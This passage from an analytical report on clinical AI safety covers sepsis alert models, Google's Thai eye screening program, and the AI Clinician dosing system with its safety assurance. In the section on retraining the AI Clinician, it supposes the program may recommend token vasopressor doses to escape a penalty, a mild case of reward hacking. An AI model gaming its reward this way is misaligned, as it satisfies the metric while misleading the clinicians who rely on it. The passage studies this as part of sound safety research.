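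An alert can also be correct but useless, if the doctor already suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers looked for the first order that suggested a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the original model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

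| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues suspect that much of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians' own judgment. Its inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise when a doctor ordered them. The alert then reflected a judgment the doctor had already made. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer (the label) gets into the data used to predict it.

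The AUC of 0.47 probably understates how well the model performed. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high one. Half of them stayed for more than 86 hours, whereas half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission. The AUC of a simple comparison model that used vital signs but not clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, as it would if the model depended on those orders.

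In two emergency department studies, the original model typically gave doctors little or no advance warning of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of cases within its intended window of six hours, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (Healio, 2022) describes a study with only 21 patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition. Their doctors ordered antibiotics a median of five minutes before the score reached the alert threshold.

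However, data from medical records cannot fully show whether alerts are useful. The Sepsis-3 definition requires that someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as a patient without sepsis. An alert for such a patient counts as a false alarm, even though these patients would have benefited most from a warning.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compares the two versions on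 the same patients across 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When each version was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

The revised model is clearly better, but clinicians may not notice much difference. At Michigan, one of the four sites, it caught 60% of cases with a specificity of 83%, and 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The original model, tested there on stays from 2018 and 2019, had the same specificity but caught only 33% of cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This share, the positive predictive value, barely rose even though sensitivity nearly doubled, because sepsis was rarer in the new data, at 4.1% of the stays counted. At the earlier prevalence of 6.6%,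 the revised model's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 20%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Some of that drop in prevalence came from excluding patients. The revised model gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless the laboratory has already reported a blood count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded those scores, along with patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. A hospital that cannot get a blood count back within an hour will have no reliable score for such patients, however well the model ranks everyone else. The AUC does not account for this delay, but emergency nurses know how long a blood count takes at a busy time of day.

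The threshold also has to be set locally. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Part of the reason is that hospitals treat different patients. The sites that did worst were large referral hospitals, where sepsis often begins after days of treatment for something else. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

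Researchers disagree about whether the revised model warns clinicians before they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found only a small loss when they counted scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. The AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinician. Dutta and colleagues also concluded that performance held up, but counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered their AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. That is a large drop, and in Kamran and colleagues' study a lactate order was the most common first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But a measure that gives more weight to correct alerts improved at the same time, so the result is hard to interpret.

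The measured performance of a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes also depends on what is counted. Most studies count each hospital stay once, using its highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compared this method with an hour-by-hour assessment of the scores in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counted by stay, the revised model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave about six false alarms for each correct alert. Assessed hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alarms for each correct alert. Part of the difference arose because half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. This bias is the reverse of the one in Kamran and colleagues' study.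 The hospitals also used the model without retraining it on their own patients, which probably lowered its performance.

To reduce the number of alarms, Wong and colleagues recommend silencing an alert for some hours after it fires. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced alerts that would have fired just before sepsis began. Their method may exaggerate the harm, because a nurse who responded to an alert at noon may still be watching the patient at four o'clock. That depends on the ward, so choosing an eight-hour silence is a clinical decision as well as a technical one.

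### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. In Thailand's public clinics, nurses photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to a specialist, whose answer may take weeks. Google developed a program that grades these photographs within minutes, and it performed well on stored images. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of what happened when clinics started using it.

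The program rejected photographs it classified as too poor to grade. Many came from rooms that the nurses could not darken. Pupils narrow in bright light, so less of the camera's flash reaches the retina and the picture comes out dark or blurred. A test on stored images can miss this problem if the images are all readable. Suppose a program grades 95% of readable photographs correctly, and a clinic photographs 100 patients. If the program rejects 20 of the pictures, only 76 patients get a correct result.

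When the program declined to grade a bad photograph, as a precaution, these clinics had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture. The patient could face a long journey and lose a day's pay. The nurse could try again, but that took time while other patients waited. The program gave instant results on a fast connection, but it ran on a remote server, so uploading each picture over the clinics' slow connections made the wait longer.

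The nurses could have described the lighting, the connection and the distance to the nearest eye specialist before the program arrived. These are part of work as done, and they don't affect how well the program grades a good photograph. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Thai programme and the Epic model among cases that illustrate gaps in responsibility for designing, checking and correcting clinical AI. The gap is easy to see in Thailand because the engineers who controlled the program had no control over the clinics' rooms.

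### Designing the response along with the alert

The original Epic model did not always fail. An emergency department in Cleveland sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as to the doctors and others treating the patient. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients got antibiotics sooner. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said the pharmacists valued the system most because it connected them to the treatment decision. A pharmacist alerted to possible sepsis can prepare the antibiotic and ask the doctor about it. The study assigned patients at random, so the comparison is stronger than most in this field. But it tested the alert and the pharmacists' involvement together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the small study that Healio describes, the same model made no difference to the time to antibiotics.

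Developers of two other sepsis systems worked with clinical staff on what should happen after an alert. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, warnings from the Sepsis Watch system go first to nurses on the rapid response team, who look after deteriorating patients across the hospital. A nurse reviews the patient's record and calls the emergency doctor if the warning seems justified. The doctor gets a call from a colleague instead of another message on a screen, and can ask questions. The system depends on experienced nurses having time to review warnings and make these calls, and another hospital could install the software without having that staff time.

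The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, asks a doctor or another clinician with similar authority to evaluate each alert and record whether they agree. Over two years it screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals and flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, a high figure for a hospital alarm, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Use of the system was associated with a 1.85-hour shorter median time to the first antibiotic order. Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues also reported in 2022 that patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if it went longer without confirmation.

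These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that TREWS saved lives, because alerts were not randomly assigned to be confirmed quickly or slowly. Sepsis is easy to confirm and treat in a patient with a fever and an infected wound, whereas a confused patient with a normal temperature may wait for hours and have a worse outlook regardless of the delay. A doctor who answers an alert promptly may also have fewer patients that evening and so give better care. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but the records contain little about how puzzling a patient was or how busy the doctor was. Adoption of TREWS depended strongly on the individual clinician, so it is hard to rule out that such differences explain the results.

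Comparing a hospital before and after it installs an alert avoids that problem, but a change in which patients are recorded as having sepsis can distort the result. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. The researchers had identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis leads staff to recognise milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 20 deaths a year. After a campaign, it records 150 cases and 22 deaths, because two of the 50 extra patients were very ill and died. The death rate has fallen from 20% to about 15%, although no one has been saved.

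The claim that working with staff made the difference is also hard to establish, because the published performance of TREWS and Sepsis Watch is generally better than that of the revised Epic model, according to Wong and colleagues. If patients at those hospitals do better, the software, the way staff respond to it, or both may be responsible. Separating these effects would take a trial in which hospitals use the same model with different arrangements for responding to its alerts.

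### How much of the fault lies in the model?

The problems in the Thai clinics, and many of those with the revised Epic model, seem to come from inputs, timing, thresholds and what happens after the model gives its result, rather than from how well the models rank patients. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) also found heavy workload and poor fit with clinical work among the failures in 18 studies of AI after development. Few of those studies followed systems in live use, though, and radiology was over-represented among those that did.

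The original Epic model does not fit this pattern because it ranked patients badly. Wong and colleagues provide good evidence that this mattered. Their four health systems switched to the revised model without changing anything else about how staff handled sepsis alerts. On the same patients, the revised model ranked better at every site, and a larger share of its alerts were correct. Better teamwork could not have produced these improvements with the old scores.

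But the ranking was probably poor for reasons that a clinician could have pointed out. A doctor knows that hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently, and that an order for antibiotics means somebody already suspects an infection. The developers built billing codes and antibiotic orders into the model. A clinician could also have pointed out the problem in another of Agyei's cases, an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by using the cost of care to estimate risk. Cost is a poor substitute for need when some patients receive less care than others who are equally ill. The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still direct help to the wrong people, much as the pneumonia model predicted deaths accurately and would have sent asthmatic patients home.

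Even a well-designed model has limits that a hospital cannot fix by changing how staff work. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the revised model's alerts were correct. Silencing repeated alerts reduces their number but does not make the rest more accurate. Staff can separate true alarms from false ones, for instance by having a nurse check each flagged patient at the bedside. But at the threshold Dutta and colleagues examined most closely, the model flagged 21% of all visits, and nurses would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

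## How is clinical knowledge turned into a requirement that can be tested?

A doctor can tell a developer in one sentence that hospitals bill inconsistently for sepsis, but knowledge about treatment is harder to pass on. Any intensive care doctor would say that a system must not leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated. But nobody can test a system against that rule until someone decides how low is dangerous, how little treatment counts as none, and which patients are exceptions. Those decisions turn the rule into a safety requirement, a testable statement of what a system must or must not do to control a named hazard.

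### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so far that organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes the traditional routine, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), give fluid until it brings no further improvement, and then start a vasopressor. More than 40% of patients who reach that last stage, septic shock, die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

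In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Like the heparin program, it was trained by reinforcement learning on old records, but it received only one reward per patient, which was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative otherwise.

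The training data came from 17,083 adults with sepsis, treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program divides each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 groups. It then works backwards from the outcome to learn the value of each dose. If patients in one group mostly survive, doses that tend to move patients into that group gain value, and so do the doses that led to the group before it. A dose on the first night can therefore gain some value from the patient's survival three months later. For each group, the program recommends the highest-valued of 25 dose combinations.

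Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI system's choice matched or beat the doctors' decision an estimated 98% of the time, based on past records.

Rewarding the program for patient survival means its designers don't have to define a good blood pressure. But the reward does little to steer the program away from dangerous doses that are rare in the records or that patients usually survived. The safety researcher Yan Jia pointed out that no fixed rules prevented the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022).

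### From a hazard to evidence

York had a method for producing such rules and testing a system against them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi published a journal version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, in 2025.

The first stage starts with a hazard in the hospital and a requirement for the whole system of people and equipment, such as "no patient with dangerously low blood pressure goes untreated". This requirement does not mention machine learning. The team then decides how much of it the model has to meet. If a doctor approves every dose, the model is responsible for less, but only to the extent that the doctor can be relied on to catch bad advice. The team also has to describe the setting where the model will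 be used. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19. Their predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds.

In the second stage, the team translates the requirement into something it can measure in the model's output. For a cancer screening program, this might be a minimum share of cancers found and a maximum share of false alarms, based on how well human experts do and how closely someone checks the results. The requirements must cover robustness, for example across different scanners, as well as performance. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they write down the "semantic gap". A doctor can interpret a vague phrase such as "dangerously low" for each patient, but a developer has to define it before the system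 is used on any patient. Clinicians and other experts then review the written requirements to see whether they still express the original intention.

The third stage sets requirements for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A well-known model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on records from patients who were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use it for women too. Label quality matters as much. In one eye-disease study, a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

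In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models and compare them on internal test data. In the fifth, people sufficiently independent of the developers verify the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. In the sixth, the team integrates the model into the wider system, tests it in realistic situations and sets up checks on whether the original assumptions still hold in use. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Each stage also contributes part of the safety case.

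AMLAS organises clinical knowledge but does not supply it. Experts or regulators are expected to provide the requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable. To set these requirements, Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the new system with existing care, following a published standard or asking people who know the setting. For sepsis treatment, there was no agreed standard to follow.

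### Four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They drew the safe limits from expert clinicians and the medical literature. They could not simply look the limits up, because experts disagree about sepsis treatment, and they had no simulator good enough to explore harmful doses without patients. They derived four hazardous scenarios from the two treatments and the two possible dosing errors, too little and too much.

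Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The table shows how many of the 984,269 decision points in the records involved a patient at risk, and how often the clinicians then made the hazardous decision.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Points at risk | Clinicians did this |
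|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and fluids of 20 mL an hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure 5 mmHg or less | No fluids | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 mmHg or more, central venous pressure 15 mmHg or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluids above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

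These statements are testable because anyone with the records can count how often a program's recommendation matches each row. They are also cruder than the concerns behind them. In scenario B, for instance, a dose just under the limit passes no matter how high the patient's blood pressure is.

In scenarios A, B and D, the original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the clinicians did, and the difference remained when the team varied the blood pressure thresholds. In scenario C, the difference was not statistically significant. The significance tests treated decisions as independent, but many came from the same patients, whose condition and treatment carry over from one point to the next. The tests therefore probably overstate how certain the differences are.

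### Teaching the program the rules

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward. Whenever a clinician's decision in the records matched one of the four scenarios, they deducted 30 points:

new reward = survival reward − 30 if the decision matches a hazardous scenario

The program was retrained with Q-learning, which calculates the value of each dose by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best option available afterwards. Deducting from the reward for a hazardous dose lowers that dose's value immediately, even if the patient went on to survive.

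The team found the 30-point penalty by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the program's recommendations, so it does not measure harm. The program loses 30 points both for leaving low blood pressure untreated and for giving too much fluid, whether or not a doctor would consider them equally bad. The melanoma threshold depended on the same kind of judgement about relative harm.

| Who chose the dose | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points | Estimated value |
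|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Modified AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The modified system made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians. More than half of that improvement existed before the retraining, which removed only 1,150 of the original system's hazardous recommendations. The clinicians' baseline is also slightly uncertain, because their counts in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Such a round difference suggests an arithmetic error, although some decisions may have matched two scenarios.

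The program still recommended 18,929 of these decisions after being trained to avoid them. A penalty lowers the value of a dose without forbidding it, so the program can still recommend the dose if the records suggest that the patients who received it did well. Sorting patients into 750 groups may also contribute. If patients with pressures of 54 and 58 mmHg fall into the same group, they receive the same advice, but it counts as hazardous only for the patient at 54 mmHg.

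A fixed rule that blocked the four decisions would reduce the count to zero, and Jia's original concern was that the system lacked such rules. But the designers would then have to choose what the system does instead. It could recommend the next-best dose, or give no advice and call a doctor. Either choice needs its own safety analysis.

The modified program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, which is plausible. But scenario A applies only to patients who receive no vasopressor, so a token dose is enough to avoid the penalty. Recommending token doses for that reason would be a mild form of reward hacking, and we can't tell it apart from better care by counting hazardous decisions.

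The four rules used to penalise decisions during retraining were also used to test the system. A fall in penalised decisions shows that the retraining worked as intended, but it is little evidence about hazards outside those rules. Festor and colleagues also counted these decisions in the training data, so under AMLAS the test resembles the developers' internal testing more than verification, which requires data that the developers have not seen. Several of the people who built the AI Clinician also helped to write the rules, retrain the system and test it.

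### Would a doctor at the bedside call these decisions unsafe?

The University of York article calls the chosen scenarios "unquestionably dangerous". Yet when patients met the conditions for scenario A, clinicians made the supposedly dangerous decision more often than not. It is more likely that many of these decisions were reasonable, and that the rule left out something the doctors knew, than that doctors in Boston regularly neglected very low blood pressure.

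Festor and colleagues trained further models to predict when clinicians would break each rule, to help explain why they did. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and were less likely to be sedated. The researchers suggest that clinicians tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Scenario B was associated with sicker patients, who may have needed a high dose at first and then stayed on it by mistake. In scenario D, clinicians tended to give large volumes of fluid to patients who were passing little urine, a common response that may harm them without helping the kidneys.

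Scenario A therefore seems the most likely of the larger categories to include good care, and it accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions. A program can make fewer hazardous decisions in total than the clinicians just by treating more patients. Learned policies seem to treat more often even without a safety penalty. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that clinicians gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, while every learned policy withheld treatment less often. Some of the extra treatment may help patients, but vasopressors and fluids can also do harm.

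No single threshold would be right for every patient. The scenario's limit of 55 mmHg is well below the traditional target of 65, so it should catch only severe cases, but Festor and colleagues acknowledge that low blood pressure has no clear definition. After some kinds of brain haemorrhage, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure above normal to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries, and scenario B could mark this as an error. Dying patients may be receiving only comfort care. The team tried to exclude them but expected that some remained. Their records would inflate the clinicians' count and distort what the program learned.

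Even so, there is a good argument for rules written by clinicians. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who look well, and those patients survive, the records make withholding treatment look safe. The pneumonia model made the same kind of error when it treated asthma as protective. A penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated counteracts this pattern, even if the threshold is imperfect.

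A more precise rule might apply only when low pressure persists, lactate is rising and the patient is receiving full treatment. But each added condition leaves fewer cases to test. Scenario C requires both low arterial and low venous pressure, and only 661 of nearly a million decision points qualified.

Clinicians who did not write a rule can also check it. The simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth. Its researchers designed unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate and had an independent panel of intensive care doctors validate them. In a pilot for the related study *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors showed 93% agreement with the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings. However, those doctors judged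 six complete cases, while the four rules use only a few numbers from each patient's record.

The estimated values in the last column of the results table do not resolve these doubts. They measure reward, not survival. To estimate them, researchers have to use records of patients whose doctors were not following the program to work out what would have happened if the doctors had followed it. Common methods give most weight to patients whose actual treatment happened to match the program's advice, and there may be very few of these. If doctors chose the program's preferred dose one time in three, only about one patient in 59,000 would match over ten decisions in a row. The matching patients may also differ from the others in ways the records do not show.

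Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety without seriously reducing performance. They attribute the fall in score from 99.5 to 90 at least partly to the reward, because the modified program's score includes deductions that the original's does not. This explanation is fair, but it also means the two scores are not directly comparable, so we cannot use them to show that performance was preserved. The original program's reported range, from 99.5 to 99.5, probably reflects a limit of the method more than real certainty about patients. The team did not compare outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions because the same difficulties would have affected that comparison.

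### Hazards that develop over several doses

The four rules judge each decision separately, but a blood pressure of 54 mmHg is more dangerous when it lasts six hours than when it lasts five minutes. The safety of a reinforcement learning program often depends on a whole sequence of actions. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for programs that learn from labelled examples, and Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that it needs changes for reinforcement learning.

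One example is a simulated vehicle that has to reach a destination through hazardous zones. A structured hazard analysis found that spending a total of about 20 time steps in the zones could seriously endanger the cargo, so the requirement limits the total time there. For a patient, a comparable requirement would limit how long low blood pressure goes untreated.

Imrie and colleagues also describe an alternative to subtracting penalties from the main reward. A designer can keep the safety cost separate and train the program to

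maximise the expected reward, subject to expected safety cost ≤ d,

where d is the largest acceptable cost. This puts the clinical judgement in plain view. A doctor can discuss whether an average of 30 minutes of untreated low pressure per patient is acceptable, while a penalty of 30 points has no obvious meaning at the bedside. However, an expected cost is an average, so a program could meet this limit while leaving a few patients untreated for hours. Those patients would need a separate requirement.

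The vehicle could also practise in a simulator, but no simulator of sepsis is accurate enough to replace patients. If a simulator misrepresented how blood pressure responds to a drug, the program would learn the wrong doses, and those doses would then pass testing in the same simulator.

A requirement can depend on the order of doses, as work on a different sepsis program shows. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) mapped the clinical workflow and analysed it for hazards. They then worked through one hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which researchers had found in an earlier program's recommendations. None of Festor and colleagues' scenarios would detect it. A high dose in one block and none in the next might each be acceptable for the patient's blood pressure at the time, but the jump between them could be dangerous.

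To limit the jump in dose, a program needs the previous dose as an input. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the patient's current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. If developers leave the previous dose out of that state, the program cannot distinguish a gradual reduction from an abrupt stop. Jia and colleagues list changing a model's inputs as one way to build in a safety barrier, and this hazard is a reason for clinicians to help choose those inputs.

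Their workflow also requires the doctor to propose a dose before seeing the program's advice, and to make the final decision afterwards. This lets researchers see whether the advice changes the doctor's mind, and in which direction. Proposing a dose first takes extra time, and Jia and colleagues would drop this step once evaluation had established confidence in the program.

### From old records to current patients

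Festor and colleagues did not test the modified system in use. Imperial College London planned to do so in stages with the AI Clinician. Its protocol for the XP1 study, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, provided for a shadow deployment in four intensive care units at two English hospital trusts. Researchers would record the doses that doctors chose and ask other doctors to assess the system. According to Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty intensive care clinicians reviewed batches of patient data, so the system's advice could not influence treatment.

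This design addresses some weaknesses of the earlier analysis. The patients were receiving modern British care, while the training records came from Boston and were at least several years old. A reviewing doctor can also consider a whole case and explain why a low blood pressure was acceptable, which is not possible by counting threshold violations. However, reviewers still see only the data and cannot examine the patient.

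The next study, XP2, was to run the system in real time on bedside computers. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* says the purpose of showing clinicians the recommendations is to assess acceptability and technical feasibility before any clinical trial. Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study. Slow progress to the bedside is common in this field. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

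### Starting from the work of an intensive care unit

The AI Clinician existed before anyone wrote its safety requirements. For Mark Sujan's test case, an intensive care pump that would adjust its own infusion rate, researchers could start by studying clinical work. In a study linked to the University of York, they examined how nurses and doctors in one English intensive care unit give intravenous infusions and derived requirements from what they learned.

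Sujan observes that a nurse who checks a pump also checks on the patient. If the pump no longer needs checking, the hospital could still require a nurse to visit the patient at set intervals. That requirement applies to staffing and routines, so a developer working only on the software would have no reason to write it. Similarly, at shift handover, a nurse who has increased a vasopressor twice overnight can explain why to the day nurse. If the pump made those changes, the hospital might require it to display each change and the readings that prompted it, in a form the day nurse can understand in a minute or two.

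A study of one unit cannot show how every hospital should use such a pump, because nurses elsewhere may look after more patients, connect drugs in a different order or have different authority to change doses. Another hospital can reuse the method, but its own staff should check the requirements.

### Working through one infusion hazard

Clinicians usually contribute to safety analysis in workshops, where a facilitator takes them through the work systematically so that they do not rely only on the accidents they remember. In failure mode and effects analysis, the group lists each step, how it could fail, what would happen to the patient and how anyone would notice. The group often scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplies the scores to decide which failures to address first.

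A hypothetical pump adjusts a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg. Its pressure sensor connects to the patient's artery through a fluid-filled tube and has to be level with the heart. A nurse raises the bed by 20 centimetres to wash the patient, but the sensor stays where it was on a separate stand. The extra column of fluid adds about 15 mmHg to the reading.

The patient's true pressure is still 65, but the pump receives a reading of 80 and reduces the drug. By the time the reading returns to 65, the true pressure has fallen to 50. The electronic record shows perfect control. A test based on scenario A would also fail to detect the problem, because the recorded pressure never falls below 55.

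An engineer who assumes that beds rarely move might score this hazard 8 for severity, 2 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 112. A nurse who raises the bed at every wash might change the frequency to 8, which brings the score to 448. The scores rank hazards only roughly, so 448 does not mean four times the risk, but the nurse's correction could move this hazard from the bottom of the list to the top.

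The group could also overlook the hazard because no component has failed. The sensor correctly measures the pressure at its own height, and the pump works as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis is better suited to such cases. In this method, the group draws a diagram of who or what controls the treatment and what information each controller receives. For each control action, it then considers four possibilities: the action is missing when needed; it occurs when it would do harm; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

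In this example, the harmful action is reducing the vasopressor when the patient's true pressure is not above the target. The group then looks for reasons the pump might do this, and an intensive care nurse is likely to think of the sensor's height. Applied to the AI Clinician, the same four scenarios cover missing treatment (A and C) and treatment that does harm (B and D), but not the timing or order of doses, where Jia and colleagues found their hazard.

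The group might now write this requirement: "When the bed height changes, the pump shall hold its current rate until a nurse confirms that the sensor is level with the heart. If nobody confirms this within two minutes, the pump shall sound an alarm." An engineer can test this with a simulated patient by raising the bed 20 centimetres and checking the infusion rate and the alarm. To meet the requirement, the pump needs a signal from the bed, which the original design may not have included.

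A nurse might object that two minutes is too short, because she needs both hands to wash the patient. A doctor might object that it is too long for a patient who starts bleeding while the pump is holding its rate. The group could have the pump ask for confirmation before the bed moves, or let it increase the dose but not reduce it while waiting. Each option needs another round of analysis. A pump that asks too often would still pass the engineer's test, but nurses may press the button without looking at the sensor.

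## When are clinicians consulted, and where does their knowledge run out?

The nurse in the pump example can correct the design only if somebody asks her while it can still change. Published accounts suggest that developers usually ask late. A 2022 systematic review found 45 articles in which clinicians gave feedback on AI tools. In 24 of them, designers described a working tool or prototype of their own. Nineteen of these teams consulted clinicians at the later stages of design, and 12 reported no feedback until the design was finished. Nine teams asked clinicians what they needed before designing anything, and five consulted them throughout.

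These counts could err in either direction. The reviewers left out projects that reported no feedback from clinicians, so developers as a whole may consult clinicians less than the counts suggest. But articles rarely record every conversation with clinicians, and the reviewers could not tell how many design teams had clinicians as members.

More recent studies report similar findings. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that involved clinical staff. In several projects, staff influenced which data the developers used or how they labelled it, but lack of time and interrupted participation were common obstacles. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, most participants reported little opportunity to shape the tools they used.

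Written guidance does little to correct this. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 frameworks for building, testing or reporting on systems derived from patient data. Nine made no recommendation about involving practitioners, and none of the 32 suggested a role for them in preparing the data or in monitoring a system after it goes live.

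The frameworks with the widest reach are reporting guidelines, which set out what a published study must describe. Developers may treat them as instructions for doing the work. Of the nine guidelines with a formal checklist, four include an item about the clinicians who will use the system, and none requires expert clinical input.

### Users and experts

Evans and colleagues distinguish two roles for clinicians. As users, they will work with the system, and developers want to know whether they understand it and will accept it. As experts, they know the disease, the treatment and the ward, and their knowledge helps determine what the system must do. Most of the frameworks that mention clinicians treat them as users.

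A company building a deterioration alert might treat nurses as users, showing them the finished screen and asking whether the colours are clear and the alerts annoying. It could instead treat them as experts and ask, before training the model, which patients worry them, how they notice that someone is getting worse, and what they do next. Their answers could change what the model predicts. By the time nurses see a finished screen, the company is unlikely to change much beyond the colours and alerts.

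A system that clinicians accept is not necessarily safe. Evans and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust an inaccurate prediction if the explanation given with it looks satisfactory. A persuasive explanation could therefore increase both clinicians' acceptance of a system and the danger it poses.

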